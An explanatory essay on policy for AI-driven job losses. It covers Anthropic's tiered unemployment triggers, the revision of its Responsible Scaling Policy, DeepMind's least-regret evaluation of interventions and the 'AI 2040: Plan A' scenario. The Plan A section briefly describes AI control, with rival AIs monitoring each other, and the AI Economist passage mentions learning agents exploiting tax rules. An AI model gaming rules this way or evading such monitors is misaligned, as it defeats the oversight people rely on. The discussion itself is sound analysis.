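Anthropic argues that each tier gives workers and the economy time to adapt, and gives policymakers time to judge whether they need the next one. The argument depends on distinguishing a temporary shock, after which the labour market recovers, from an enduring restructuring, in which demand for human work stays much lower. The two may look alike at first, as they do in Korinek and Suh's wage paths. A government that misjudges which one it faces could build a permanent programme for a temporary recession, or let support expire when the old jobs will not return. It could also do damage by tying income more closely to employment, so Anthropic expects some Tier 1 and Tier 2 tools to be phased out if conditions approach Tier 3.

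Longer benefits give households time, but they give the government time only if unemployment stays below the next threshold while officials gather evidence. Paying benefits doesn't slow automation. Suppose ordinary unemployment stays at 4 per cent and the number of people displaced by AI doubles every six months. Unemployment would then take over 15 months to rise from 5 to 10 per cent, but only about five more to pass the peak of April 2020, so the government would have less time as its decisions got harder. During the pandemic, many states needed months just to pay out extensions that Congress had already approved.

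The claim is stronger if each tier builds something the next one needs. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) makes this argument for a plan that has near-, medium- and long-term stages but no unemployment thresholds. For example, a state could modernise its payment system for unemployment insurance and later use it to deliver a much larger transfer. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) objects to waiting at all, arguing that uncertainty about the pace of job losses is no excuse for failing to help workers today.

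### Which indicator, and at what level?

Anthropic chose the unemployment rate because it is familiar, published regularly and a direct measure of the labour market's health. But the rate counts only people who have no job, are available for work and have looked for it in the past four weeks. It leaves out an illustrator who has given up looking, and one whose full-time job has shrunk to ten hours a week.

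Anthropic therefore also wants governments to watch labour force participation, underemployment, wages and labour's share of income, but it sets no thresholds for them. Yet in a model from its own research arm, labour's share can fall by about four percentage points while unemployment stays below 5 per cent.

Successful Tier 1 measures could make the problem worse. AI Frontiers credits Germany's *Kurzarbeit*, under which firms cut hours and the state replaces part of the lost pay, with preventing a rise in unemployment in the 2008 crisis. In a lasting restructuring, such a scheme might keep unemployment below 10 per cent for years, so that Tier 2 would never begin even as the amount of paid work fell.

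Adding a second indicator helps, but planners then have to decide how to combine the two. If support starts when either unemployment or pay crosses its threshold, the plan will miss fewer crises but raise more false alarms. If both have to cross, the reverse is true. A false alarm that extends unemployment insurance costs little, since few people claim it when jobs are plentiful. A false alarm that triggers rules to slow automation costs much more. It would make sense to give these measures different triggers, though Anthropic places both in Tier 2.

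Unemployment has reached 10 per cent only three times since the Second World War, in the early 1980s, 2009 and 2020, so a plan with that threshold would not have taken effect in most recessions. A trigger can instead respond to a rise in unemployment. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed automatic payments to households once the three-month average unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. Her rule reacts much sooner, but it was also triggered in mid-2024, and no recession followed.

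### The cost of a late reading

Suppose displacement doubles every six months and the figures arrive three months late. Three months is half a doubling period, so when the government reads 10 per cent, the actual rate is

10 × 2^(3/6) ≈ 14.1 per cent.

This calculation treats everyone out of work as displaced by AI. If 4 of the 10 percentage points are ordinary unemployment, only the other 6 grow, and the rate is 4 + 6 × 1.41, or about 12.5 per cent. If Congress then takes three months to pass a bill, the rate reaches 20 per cent on the first calculation and 16 per cent on the second.

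Planners can correct for a known delay by setting the threshold lower. With a three-month delay, support would start at 10 per cent actual unemployment if the trigger were set at a reading of about 7 per cent on the simple calculation, or 8 per cent on the other. With a six-month delay, the trigger would have to be 5 or 7 per cent respectively. But nobody would know the doubling time in advance, and a 5 per cent trigger would also start support in a mild downturn unrelated to AI.

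Official US figures come out faster than those in the example. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published its October survey in *The Employment Situation* (2026) on 6 November, about three weeks after the survey week of 12 October ended. With this lag alone, the actual rate would be just under 11 by the time a reading of 10 was published. The rest of the delay comes from caution and administration. Monthly figures are noisy. In the household survey, a change in employment has to be about 650,000 to be statistically significant. A sensible trigger would therefore use an average of several months, and states would still have to process the claims.

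An automatic trigger removes the wait for a vote, which is probably the longest delay and certainly the least predictable. To limit the risk of committing money early, Congress could have the payments end after a year unless it renews them. People would then get help while Congress debates.

### Attribution and manipulation

Unlike unemployment insurance, other parts of the plan require the government to establish that AI caused job losses. A government can't regulate the pace of AI displacement, or tell a temporary shock from an enduring one, without some idea of how many jobs have been lost to AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics classifies unemployed people as job losers, job leavers, new entrants or people returning to the labour force, and none of these categories identifies losses caused by AI.

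A recession would make it harder to tell which job losses AI caused. AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that up to 90 per cent of job losses from automation occur in the first year of recessions. If the same happens with AI, unemployment will reach 10 per cent when demand is weak and firms are automating, and both may contribute to each dismissal. Asking employers won't settle the cause, because firms and workers have a reason to blame AI if the state compensates only people who lose their jobs to it, and firms have a reason to blame the economy if the state taxes them for replacing people.

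A single employer has little influence on the national unemployment rate, which comes from a survey of about 60,000 households. This is an advantage over figures on AI use, which the AI companies would have to supply. However, Haver Analytics' *U.S. Employment and the Unemployment Rate Rose in November* (2025) reports that the government shutdown prevented any household survey in October 2025. The November rate was first published as 4.6 per cent and is now 4.5, a revision that matters little unless the threshold lies between the two numbers. A plan needs a rule for missing months, and it should probably let payments continue when a later revision takes the rate back below the threshold.

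### The trigger Congress set in 1970

The United States already has an automatic measure of the kind Anthropic recommends. Congress created Extended Benefits in 1970 to lengthen unemployment insurance in states with high unemployment, usually by 13 weeks on top of the normal 26. Anthropic notes that the program's triggers can activate late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions.

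The standard trigger uses the insured unemployment rate, which is the number of people drawing regular benefits as a percentage of workers covered by the insurance. The rate must be at least 5 per cent over 13 weeks and at least 20 per cent above the average for the same weeks in the previous two years. States can add other triggers, including one based on total unemployment, but not all have, so two people with the same work history can get different support if they live in different states.

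This rule would work badly for AI displacement. The insured rate leaves out graduates who have never had a job and people whose benefits have run out, yet Anthropic cites early evidence that employment has grown more slowly for entry-level workers in the most exposed occupations. A state can also lower its insured rate by making benefits harder to get. And because the rule compares unemployment with the previous two years, a state where the insured rate rose to 9 per cent and stayed there would eventually fail the test, even though its residents would still need help.

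Anthropic wants benefit extensions to be automatic and uniform across states. It cites research on the Great Recession and the pandemic that found longer benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work and helped families keep up essential spending. This is good evidence for a temporary shock but weaker evidence for a lasting restructuring, in which people might draw benefits for years and no recovery would end the extension.

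### What the November 2026 figures show

The latest US figures, published on 4 December 2026, are far from Tier 2. The table draws on IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026), ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs* (2026) and the official release for October.

| Indicator | October 2026 | November 2026 |
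|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.1% | 4.0% |
| Labour force participation | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| Change in payroll jobs | +144,000 (revised) | −6,000 |
| Hourly pay, change over 12 months | +3.1% | +3.0% |
| People working part-time who want full-time work | 4.8 million | 4.5 million |
| People who have stopped looking because they see no jobs | 448,000 | 328,000 |
| Unemployed for at least 27 weeks | 2.0 million | 1.9 million |

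Another ten million people would have to be out of work for unemployment to reach 10 per cent, so the figures rule out mass displacement so far. Involuntary part-time work has also fallen, which suggests that displacement isn't taking the form of shorter hours either.

The low unemployment rate is less reassuring because the labour force has about 1.04 million fewer people than a year earlier. If all of them had stayed and failed to find work, the rate would be about 4.6 per cent. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) attributes the smaller supply of workers to retirements and the Trump administration's immigration policy. It also reports that some economists think the country may now need to add almost no jobs a month to keep unemployment from rising. Whatever effect AI has on jobs, unemployment is harder to raise to a threshold of 10 per cent in such an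 economy.

Evidence by industry is mixed. Financial firms have cut 129,000 jobs since May 2025, according to REBusinessOnline's *U.S. Employment Falls Well Short of Forecasts, 6,000 Jobs Lost in November*, and the information industry shrank in August, September and October. But professional and business services, which also employ many people in exposed occupations, gained 269,000 jobs in the year to October. AI is also creating work, since spending on data centre construction has nearly doubled in a year. Unemployment among people aged 25 and over with a degree was 2.6 per cent in October, but that figure leaves out most new graduates.

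None of this shows that AI caused November's weak hiring, which CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links to interest rates and inflation. But AI could have displaced 0.1 per cent of the labour force so far, or about 170,000 people, without a visible change in the monthly rate. If that share doubled every six months, it would reach 6 per cent in about three years, with three quarters of the increase coming in the third year.

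### Do advance commitments bind?

A trigger is useful only if the people who set it act when it fires. Anthropic has made one well-known commitment of this type, about catastrophic risks rather than jobs. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required stricter safeguards for a model that reached certain dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards aren't ready.

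Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned some of the stronger ones it had promised for later into recommendations for the whole industry. It now publishes nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. An April update clarified that Anthropic can still pause whenever it thinks that appropriate.

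When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) said its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial ran into the problem of the late reading again, because more powerful models were available before it ended. Governments had also acted slowly, and the company thought it might be impossible to provide the strictest safeguards alone.

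*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes two further reasons. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others carried on, less responsible developers could take the lead. The old policy also gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since a declaration meant heavy costs or even a pause. Whoever pays for the response to a trigger should not be the one who decides whether the trigger has been met.

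Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions explicitly allowed for weaker safeguards if competitors didn't adopt similar ones. He conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". In the post's comments on the forum LessWrong, one critic replied that Anthropic employees had used that image more than a dozen times, and that people who can change a commitment at any time haven't committed to anything. Another said people had based career decisions on the pledge. Karnofsky answered that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally, and that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, TheZvi complained that the company now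 relies on arguments that it finds reasonable itself.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, then came to prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept. They still worry that the change makes the release of a model with unacceptable risks more likely, and that the company largely judges its own progress.

The earlier policy did have some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards, at reasonable cost, although it wasn't sure its models had crossed the threshold. It withdrew the pledge before reaching the levels at which keeping it might have been very expensive. It had left those levels largely undefined because it was hard to specify the right safeguards for models several generations away. It had also hoped that by the time such models arrived, governments would help with safeguards that one company couldn't provide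 alone.

The plan for job losses also has detailed measures for the early tiers and an open list for the most expensive one. Anthropic says it is willing to pay its "fair share" of the cost, but a government that relies on this would do better to pass the tax while the companies still support it. Congress can break its promises too, but only by holding a vote, and the unemployment program Extended Benefits has been law since 1970.

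## Google DeepMind's search for least-regret policies

Anthropic's plan adds measures as unemployment rises, so it depends on well-chosen thresholds. Google DeepMind has looked for measures that a government wouldn't much regret at any level of disruption. Its 2026 paper *Economic Policy for AGI* assesses 24 interventions in labour markets, welfare and taxation under conditions that range from mild shocks, where displaced workers soon find other jobs, to a "post-labour asymptote", where the economy needs practically no human work.

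The researchers used an automated evaluation method involving several agents. They recommend a phased strategy centered on a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy (government help for selected industries). The abstract gives no scores and does not rank the other measures, so the recommendation is best judged by how such a tax would work as disruption gets worse.

### How a negative income tax works

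An ordinary income tax takes money from people who earn more than a certain amount. A negative income tax also pays money to people who earn less. The economist Milton Friedman made the idea popular in 1962. The government sets a guarantee, *G*, which goes to people with no income, and a withdrawal rate, *t*, at which the payment shrinks as income, *Y*, rises:

payment = G − t × Y

The payment reaches zero at the break-even income, *G*/*t*. With a hypothetical guarantee of $12,000 a year and a withdrawal rate of 50 per cent, this income is $24,000.

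| Earnings | Payment | Total income |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| $10,000 | $7,000 | $17,000 |
| $20,000 | $2,000 | $22,000 |
| $24,000 | $0 | $24,000 |

Earning more always leaves a person better off, though she keeps only half of each extra dollar. A withdrawal rate of 30 per cent would let her keep more, but it would raise the break-even income to $40,000 and bring in many more claimants. Cutting the guarantee saves money but leaves people who have no other income with less, and every version of the tax involves trade-offs like these.

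The payments suit a phased strategy because they rise automatically when earnings fall. If an illustrator's earnings fall from $20,000 to $10,000, her payment rises by $5,000. Nobody has to declare that unemployment has crossed a threshold or establish whether she lost work because of AI or a recession.

She also qualifies without losing her job, which may matter early on. Alex Imas, Google DeepMind's director of AGI economics, expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment. He draws this from *The Economics of Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), which argues that tests of single AI agents miss much of what will change the economy, because firms also depend on how well agents work together. If he is right, negative income tax payments would start to rise while the unemployment rate was still normal.

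The tax would do little for the middle class, however. If cognitive pay fell by 42 per cent, as in one version of Anthropic's extreme scenario, someone who would have earned $90,000 would get about $52,000. That is far above the break-even income, so she would receive nothing. It protects people from poverty, but somebody with a mortgage based on her old salary would need other help, such as wage insurance.

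The illustrator would also wait months for her money if the tax office worked from last year's return. Britain's Universal Credit, a benefit that works similarly but usually requires claimants to look for work, avoids most of this delay by using employers' monthly payroll reports. A government that wants the tax as its anchor would have to build a similar reporting system in advance.

### Paying for it when wages fall

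Near the post-labour end of the range, almost everybody earns nothing and receives the full guarantee. The negative income tax then becomes a basic income for everyone who doesn't live off capital, and the government has to fund it from something other than wages.

In a hypothetical economy of 100 adults, ten have no earnings, 20 earn $12,000 a year and 70 earn $60,000. The payments cost $240,000 a year, which the state can cover by taxing earnings above $24,000 at 9.5 per cent. If AI displaces 30 of the 70 better-paid workers and they find no other work, the cost rises to $600,000 and taxable earnings fall from $2.52 million to $1.44 million. The tax rate then has to be almost 42 per cent to fund the payments alone. If everyone loses their job, there are no earnings left to tax.

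RAND's *Tax Policy Options to Promote Employment and Mitigate Federal Revenue Impacts* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of US federal revenue comes from taxes on labour. It cites estimates that AI could displace 10 to 15 per cent of working hours over 10 to 15 years. Its options for replacing the revenue include a value-added tax, a wealth tax, higher taxes on long-term capital gains, and a corporate tax that rises with profit per head. Each of these would make a negative income tax more durable, but opponents could block any of them.

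In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho set aside how the state raises its revenue to get a cleaner comparison of ways to share it out. But for a plan that has to work at every level of disruption, the source of the money may matter more than the formula for paying it out.

There is decent evidence on one common objection, that people would stop working. The United States ran four experiments with negative income taxes between 1968 and 1982. On average, husbands cut their work by about two full-time weeks a year and wives by about three. But most of the experiments made payments for only a few years, as the families knew, and jobs were available to those who wanted them. If AI did most of the work, a small fall in the number of people looking for jobs would hardly matter, so this objection is mainly a reason for caution in the mild scenarios.

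### Regret and the minimax-regret rule

To calculate regret, a policy's shortfall from the best available one, let V(p, s) be the value of policy *p* in scenario *s*. The regret is then

R(p, s) = max_q V(q, s) − V(p, s)

where *q* runs over every policy on the list, including *p* itself. The best policy in a scenario therefore has a regret of zero there. The minimax-regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, looks up each policy's largest regret in any scenario and chooses the policy for which that figure is smallest:

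p* = arg min_p max_s R(p, s)

Suppose a finance ministry scores three policies under mild, medium and severe disruption. The third is a capital dividend, an equal payment to every citizen from the state's shares in AI companies. The scores are invented.

| Policy | Scores: mild, medium, severe | Regrets: mild, medium, severe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 8, 4, 0 | 0, 3, 9 | 9 |
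| Negative income tax | 6, 7, 6 | 2, 0, 3 | 3 |
| Capital dividend | 2, 5, 9 | 6, 2, 0 | 6 |

The negative income tax is the least-regret choice, although it is the best policy only under medium disruption. Retraining is ideal if little happens and useless if most jobs disappear, while the dividend has the opposite problem. The ministry didn't need to know how likely any scenario was, which is the rule's main appeal for a subject where forecasts differ by decades.

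DeepMind's abstract puts "least regret" in quotation marks and mentions neither a formula nor the minimax rule. Policy writers often use the phrase loosely for a measure that a government would be content to have in any plausible future. The paper describes its strategy as a "resilient and adaptable foundation", which fits this looser sense better but doesn't rule out a calculation. This sense is close to the robustness that Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) look for in fiscal policy. The minimax rule, by contrast, can reject a policy that is acceptable in every scenario if another option would have done much better in one of them.

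### A new option can reverse the order

Now an adviser adds a fourth policy, public ownership of every AI company. It scores 0 under mild disruption, 0 under medium and 20 under severe.

The best score in the severe scenario is now 20 instead of 9. This raises the income tax's largest regret from 3 to 14 and the dividend's from 6 to 11, so the dividend now ranks above the income tax even though neither policy's scores have changed. Public ownership itself ranks first, with a largest regret of 8, and retraining ranks last, with 20.

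Parliament then refuses to consider public ownership. If the ministry strikes it off the list, the income tax is the best choice again, but if the ministry keeps it as a measure of what was possible, it chooses the dividend. Decision theorists have known since the 1950s that minimax regret behaves this way, and many regard it as a serious defect, since an option that nobody will choose shouldn't affect the choice between two others. The rule's defenders can reply that regret is supposed to depend on what was available, and a government that could have had 20 has lost more by settling for 6. Even so, two ministries with identical beliefs about the income tax and the dividend could choose differently because one ministry's adviser thought of another option.

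The result depends on the choice of scenarios as much as on the choice of options. If the original three policies are also tested in a fourth scenario with no paid work at all, retraining might score 0, the income tax 2, because its funding has collapsed, and the dividend 10. The income tax's largest regret is then 8, so the dividend becomes the least-regret choice, with 6. DeepMind's researchers included a similar extreme and still recommended the income tax. That makes sense if they assumed that capital would pay for it, or if they meant later phases to bring in other sources of income.

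Even the choice of rating scale can determine which policy ranks first. On a scale that stops at 10, public ownership couldn't score 20 under severe disruption. A score of 10 would raise the income tax's largest regret only to 4, so the income tax would stay in first place. Using a ten-point scale therefore means assuming that no policy can be vastly better than the rest, even in a scenario where much of a country's income might be at stake.

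Assigning probabilities to the scenarios would remove the problem of the added option. If the ministry gave the three original scenarios chances of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, the average scores would be 6.0 for retraining, 6.3 for the income tax, 3.6 for the dividend and 2.0 for public ownership. Adding an option couldn't change the order of the others, because each policy's average depends only on its own results. But the ministry would have to defend those percentages, and with a 70 per cent chance of mild disruption and 20 per cent of medium, retraining would score highest instead of the income tax.

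These calculations also assume that a government picks one policy and keeps it. A phased strategy can begin with the income tax and add a dividend later, which lowers the regret of starting with the wrong policy. The size of that reduction depends on how long the later measure takes to prepare. Lawmakers can raise a guarantee in weeks if the payment system exists, but a fund has to buy its shares while they are still affordable. A planner who expects to need the dividend therefore has a reason to start the fund in the first phase, even though it looks like a poor choice in the mild scenario.

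### Two ways to evaluate a policy with agents

"Multi-agent evaluation" can refer to two different procedures. In one, researchers simulate people living under a policy and observe what happens to them. In the other, several AI models read a description of a policy and a scenario and score the likely results, perhaps with one model arguing for the policy and another against it. DeepMind calls its approach an "evaluation methodology" and applies it to 24 very different interventions, which suggests the second procedure more than the first, but the phrase could cover either.

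*The AI Economist* (2021) is a well-known example of the simulation approach. Its agents gather materials, trade them and build houses, and they adapt as a second program learns to set their taxes. In one experiment, only the most skilled builder earned enough to pay the second-highest tax rate. Raising that rate still changed the incomes of the two least skilled agents, because the skilled builder bought fewer materials. The agents also learned to exploit the tax rules under some schedules, but not under one modelled on US federal income tax.

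Judges could easily overlook effects like these, since they appear only when people respond to a policy and to one another. But a simulation can include only the behaviour its designers allowed for. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) uses a simulated economy, extended to include a basic income, in which households choose how much to work, save and spend as their productivity changes at random. Each household sees its own finances and some averages for other groups. Such a model can estimate how a basic income affects working hours, but not whether people without jobs feel useless or whether a legislature would repeal the policy.

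If a simulated economy with a basic income happens to get luckier households than the one without it, the policy looks better than it is. Researchers can reduce this problem by "pairing seeds", which means giving both versions the same random shocks. This helps only if the results of the two runs tend to rise and fall together, and a policy that changes behaviour a great deal can weaken that correlation.

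### How far to trust the scores

AI judges are cheap to run and can apply the same instructions to every policy. A panel of human economists would struggle to score 24 interventions at many levels of disruption. However, the AI judges' consistency is less valuable if they all make the same mistake.

Suppose each judge's score has a random error with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average of *n* judges is then

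σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If a judge's typical error is 2 points, averaging ten judges with independent errors reduces it to about 0.6. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging ten reduces it only to 1.6, and averaging a thousand would still leave it above 1.5. Copies of one model have the same training data, so their errors probably correlate strongly, and giving them different roles may help less than it appears to.

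Errors of 1.6 points in two scores are enough to change the winner in the ministry's example. If the income tax's severe score falls from 6 to 4.4 and the dividend's mild score rises from 2 to 3.6, their largest regrets become 4.6 and 4.4 respectively. The minimax rule is especially sensitive to such errors because a policy's rank can depend on a single bad score.

Work with real data gives some idea of how often AI policy evaluations go wrong. Hindustan Times' *AI is swallowing maths. Is economics next?* describes Autonomous Policy Evaluation, a University of Zurich programme in which AI writes economics papers on the effects of existing laws. When David Yanagizawa-Drott, who started it, and his colleague Olaf Willner had an AI verifier check 1,000 of these papers, it found severe errors in 842 and passed none as error-free. A separate check of 100 papers written by human economists and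 accepted by leading journals found grave errors in one in ten. The two checks used different procedures, and an AI verifier can be wrong too, so the error rates are only roughly comparable.

Those papers were at least about events that had happened, such as Switzerland's ban on second homes. Nobody has data on a negative income tax in an economy without jobs. A model asked to score that policy has to reason from what people have written about it. Economists have written favourably about negative income taxes for sixty years, so a high score might partly reflect the policy's reputation.

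Researchers could test for some of these faults by describing a policy without naming it, changing the order in which the judges read the options, or using models from several companies. They could also ask for scores on policies whose results are known, such as the experiments of 1968 to 1982, though a model may reproduce the published findings from its training data. A ministry could treat scores that passed these tests as careful guesses about an unfamiliar economy.

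### The shorter essay on 11 policies

In an essay also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas (2026) evaluate 11 policies under four headings: agency and democratic empowerment, welfare and resilience, durability across scenarios, and feasibility and implementation. Julian Jacobs is an economist and research scientist at Google DeepMind. The essay came out on 9 July 2026, and its current version dates from 17 September.

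Only durability resembles regret, since it concerns how well a policy holds up when the scenario changes. The heading on agency covers something that a calculation based on income would miss. A negative income tax gives people money but no influence over the companies or officials who provide it. Shares with voting rights or a job might give them some. Someone who thinks a good society after AGI needs more than adequate incomes could therefore prefer a policy that does worse on welfare.

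Cutting a list from 24 policies to 11 makes it easier to read. Under the minimax-regret rule, the cut is harmless only if the best score in every scenario stays the same, so removing a policy that never comes first does not affect the regret of the other policies. Removing an ambitious measure that scores very well in the severe scenario and very badly elsewhere can change the whole ranking, as the example of public ownership showed. Such measures are also the most likely to seem unrealistic and be left off a short list.

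### Feasibility and Google's interest

Jacobs and Imas treat feasibility as a separate criterion, and how planners combine it with the other three can change which policy ranks first. Suppose one policy scores 9, 8 and 8 on the other criteria but only 2 on feasibility, while a rival scores 6 on all four. The first policy has the higher simple average, 6.75 to 6. But a policy has to pass to do any good, and if the feasibility scores mean a 20 per cent and a 60 per cent chance of becoming law, the rival's expected score on the other criteria is more than twice as high.

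The negative income tax has a discouraging political record. In 1969 President Nixon proposed a similar guaranteed income for families. The House of Representatives passed it in 1970, but it failed in the Senate, where conservatives disliked paying people who didn't work and many liberals thought the guarantee too low. Feasibility can change quickly in a crisis, though. In the spring of 2020 the United States sent payments to most households within weeks of passing the law that authorized them. A large transfer is probably much more politically feasible under severe disruption than under mild disruption, and a single feasibility score can't reflect that difference.

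*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a May 2026 essay, is sceptical of redistribution plans from AI companies in general. It argues that the people affected usually have to extract a social contract from the powerful, and that a company can't hand one down to a public that hasn't decided what it wants. It also says that nobody yet knows what an economy with AGI will look like. DeepMind's researchers might well agree, since that uncertainty is a reason to prefer adaptable policies. The argument about the social contract is harder to answer with a better evaluation method. It suggests asking voters and unions which policies to consider, and what a good result would be, before scoring the policies.

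Google would also be among the companies most affected. A negative income tax paid from general revenue spreads its cost over all taxpayers, whereas a tax on AI output or a compulsory transfer of shares would fall heavily on Google and its competitors. A negative income tax would also support the incomes of consumers, some of whom buy what Google's advertisers sell. None of this is evidence that the company's interest shaped the recommendation, and many economists unconnected to Google have favoured the same policy.

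Google hasn't committed to anything either. Jacobs and Imas published their essay through the DeepMind Institute, a platform that researchers from Google and Google DeepMind started. Its disclaimer describes the pieces as conversation starters that reflect their authors' ideas, not Google's official view. A government that adopted the recommendation could not assume that Google would support the taxes to pay for it.

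Outsiders who want to check for bias could rerun the scoring with other companies' models, but they should probably look even harder at how the researchers chose the 24 interventions. A commercial interest can affect a minimax ranking even if no one alters a score, because leaving out one policy that would cost AI companies a lot may change which of the others ranks first.

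## AI 2040: Plan A, a recommended path written as a scenario

Google DeepMind's researchers looked for policies that a government could keep however AI affects work, whereas the AI Futures Project chose one future and worked out, year by year, how to get there. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040. Its six authors, four of whom also wrote *AI 2027*, expect the present race to end in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, and they call their alternative Plan A.

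### Recommended policies and predicted effects

Plan A recommends policies that its authors don't expect governments to adopt, and it predicts what would happen if governments did adopt them. The story is therefore normative in its choice of policies and exploratory in its account of their effects.

Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the scenario's rule is that America makes only good choices and everyone else behaves naturally, which includes trying to thwart America when that benefits them. China therefore needs its own reasons to sign an agreement.

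Presenting a plan as a story makes it hard to tell advice from forecast. In one scene, an American president telephones Xi Jinping and the two agree to ban a training method. The scene combines advice, which is to make the call, with a forecast of how Xi would answer. Replying to a critic in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project says it wishes it had separated the two better and partly blames the format.

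### The deal of 2029

At the start of the story, AI companies are close to automating their own research, and several alarming incidents have convinced the US government that it is losing control. Slowing only American companies would let China catch up, so in 2029 the government proposes joint rules. China accepts because it shares some of the fears and, being behind, would benefit from rules that keep the two countries level. Without the deal, companies would have fully automated AI research in 2030.

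The two governments begin by tracking down advanced AI chips. Only a few companies can design them and only a few factories can make them, so inspectors can follow new ones from the factory. Most existing chips sit in data centres too large to hide, and sales records lead to many of the others. *AI 2040: Plan A* estimates that governments could find 98.5 per cent of them. All these chips then go to licensed data centres that both sides can inspect, though each country still regulates its own companies. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the monitoring equipment would add between 0.1 and 1 per cent to the cost of a new data centre.

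Companies also have to publish how they train their models, including the algorithms and alignment methods. Customers' queries to an AI stay private, and companies are not allowed to release the weights of advanced models. Much of the training data goes into a closed database that only AI systems can audit in full. "AI 2040: Plan A" gives two reasons for this openness. Outsiders could see which values a company was putting into its AI, and companies would have less reason to race for better algorithms if rivals got them immediately. With this access, dozens of companies in several countries would catch up.

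The deal slows AI software progress but lets computing power keep growing. If it collapsed after some years, the race would resume with ten or a hundred times as many chips. "AI 2040: Plan A" therefore proposes that each side be able to destroy the other's new data centres, an arrangement called mutually assured compute destruction. America builds its centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, where the rival can destroy them without starting a world war. The chips also stop working unless the rival keeps sending an authorisation signal. Each country keeps roughly as many chips in reserve as it had before the deal, so a collapse should return everyone to about where they started.

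### Why the plan doesn't go slower

A deal that simply stopped AI for fifty years would probably not last. Alexander points to New START, the nuclear arms treaty that Russia suspended in 2023 and that expired in 2026, and to the Iran nuclear agreement, which barely lasted two years. He also mentions the 1.5 per cent of chips that inspectors might miss. The authors calculate that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to become decisive. Meanwhile, ordinary hardware and published algorithms would keep improving until a dangerous system no longer needed a data centre the size of a city.

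The two countries therefore set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI that matches the best human experts at nearly everything. The plan relies mainly on control for safety at this stage, which means guarding and watching AI systems so closely that they can't do serious damage even if they try. AI systems from rival companies monitor one another, and human teams keep testing the defences. Billions of expert-level AI systems then work on alignment. In the story, lie detectors for both people and AI are reliable by 2037.

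Around 2040, governments hand control of what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer to AI they trust. A president still decides on taxes and schools, but an AI that controls the nuclear missiles would refuse an order to launch them in a coup. Superintelligence follows soon after. Alexander says the gap is short for the sake of the story, and that if the trusted AI asked for time until 2100, people should grant it.

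80,000 Hours reports that the pause can continue indefinitely after 2040 if nobody has solved alignment by then. But every reason for not going slower would then be stronger. By 2040, a secret project begun in 2029 would have been running for over a decade, and the treaty would have lasted five times as long as the agreement with Iran.

### An economy that doubles every year

According to 80,000 Hours, output in the scenario is growing by about 85 per cent a year by 2032–33, a rate that doubles it every 13 or 14 months. By comparison, growth in Anthropic's extreme scenario is 15.4 per cent. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favourable review, puts the plan's growth at just over 80 per cent a year from 2033 to 2039, which would multiply output about 61 times in seven years. The reviewer's own guess is 30 to 60 per cent a year, which would multiply output between 6 and 27 times over the same period.

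Growth would be even faster if the governments did not limit it. They let the production of robots and AI chips grow at most fourfold a year, and they confine AI-run industry to special zones that all the parties can inspect. One purpose of these limits is to preserve the balance of power. Alexander calculates that if America grew by 150 per cent a year and China by 100 per cent, America's economy would gain a ninefold advantage within ten years.

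By 2036–37 only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work. The rest live on a citizens' dividend, a payment that is equal for everyone and rises with the supply of computing power. The money comes from the permits companies must buy for robots and chips. In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots, and a permit costs around $200,000. If each robot needed one permit at that price, the state would collect $16 trillion, or roughly $46,000 for each of 350 million Americans. That is close to the $45,000 dividend the review gives for that year, without counting the chip permits.

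This addresses a problem with the negative income tax, which is that the state can't tax wages once they disappear. However, the permits are valuable only while companies badly want more robots than the cap allows, and a government that depends on the revenue from them has a reason to keep robots scarce. The later figures are also hard to follow. Alexander has the dividend rise from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for steeply falling prices. That is a 64-fold increase in two years, but the caps allow production to rise only 16-fold. More expensive permits or the price adjustment would have to account for the rest.

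The reviewer expects a large shock to employment by 2031, before the caps on robots take effect. If that is right, people would need something like Anthropic's longer unemployment insurance until the first dividend arrived. Robots may be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, because caps based on the number each country already has would favour China, while a limit per person would reduce China's lead.

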